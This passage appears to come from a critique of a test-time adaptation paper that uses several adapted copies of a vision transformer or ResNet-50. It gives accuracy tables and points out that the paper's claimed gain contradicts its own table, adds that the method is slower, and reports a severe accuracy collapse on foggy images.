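| Vision transformer, mixed corruptions | 29.9 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 61.4 |
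| ResNet-50, changing class balance | 30.6 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-50, mixed corruptions | 30.6 | 38.1 | 33.1 | 34.4 |

For the vision transformer, simple averaging produced most of the improvement over a single model, and the penalty added less than one point. Adding horizontally and vertically flipped copies of each image raised accuracy on the one-at-a-time test from 63.1 to 64.7 per cent. This again depends on domain knowledge, namely that flipping an image does not change the correct answer.

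The paper's text reports a three-point gain over the best existing method for ResNet-50 on mixed corruptions, but its table shows an existing single-model method doing 3.8 points better than the new one. The new method also takes more computation, needing 351 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 134 seconds for the single-model method it builds on.

Keeping several copies does not guarantee that any of them is good. ResNet-50 without adaptation was 33.6 per cent accurate on foggy images with a changing class balance. Accuracy fell to 15.8 per cent with three adapted copies and the gradient penalty, and to 1.4 per cent with simple averaging.
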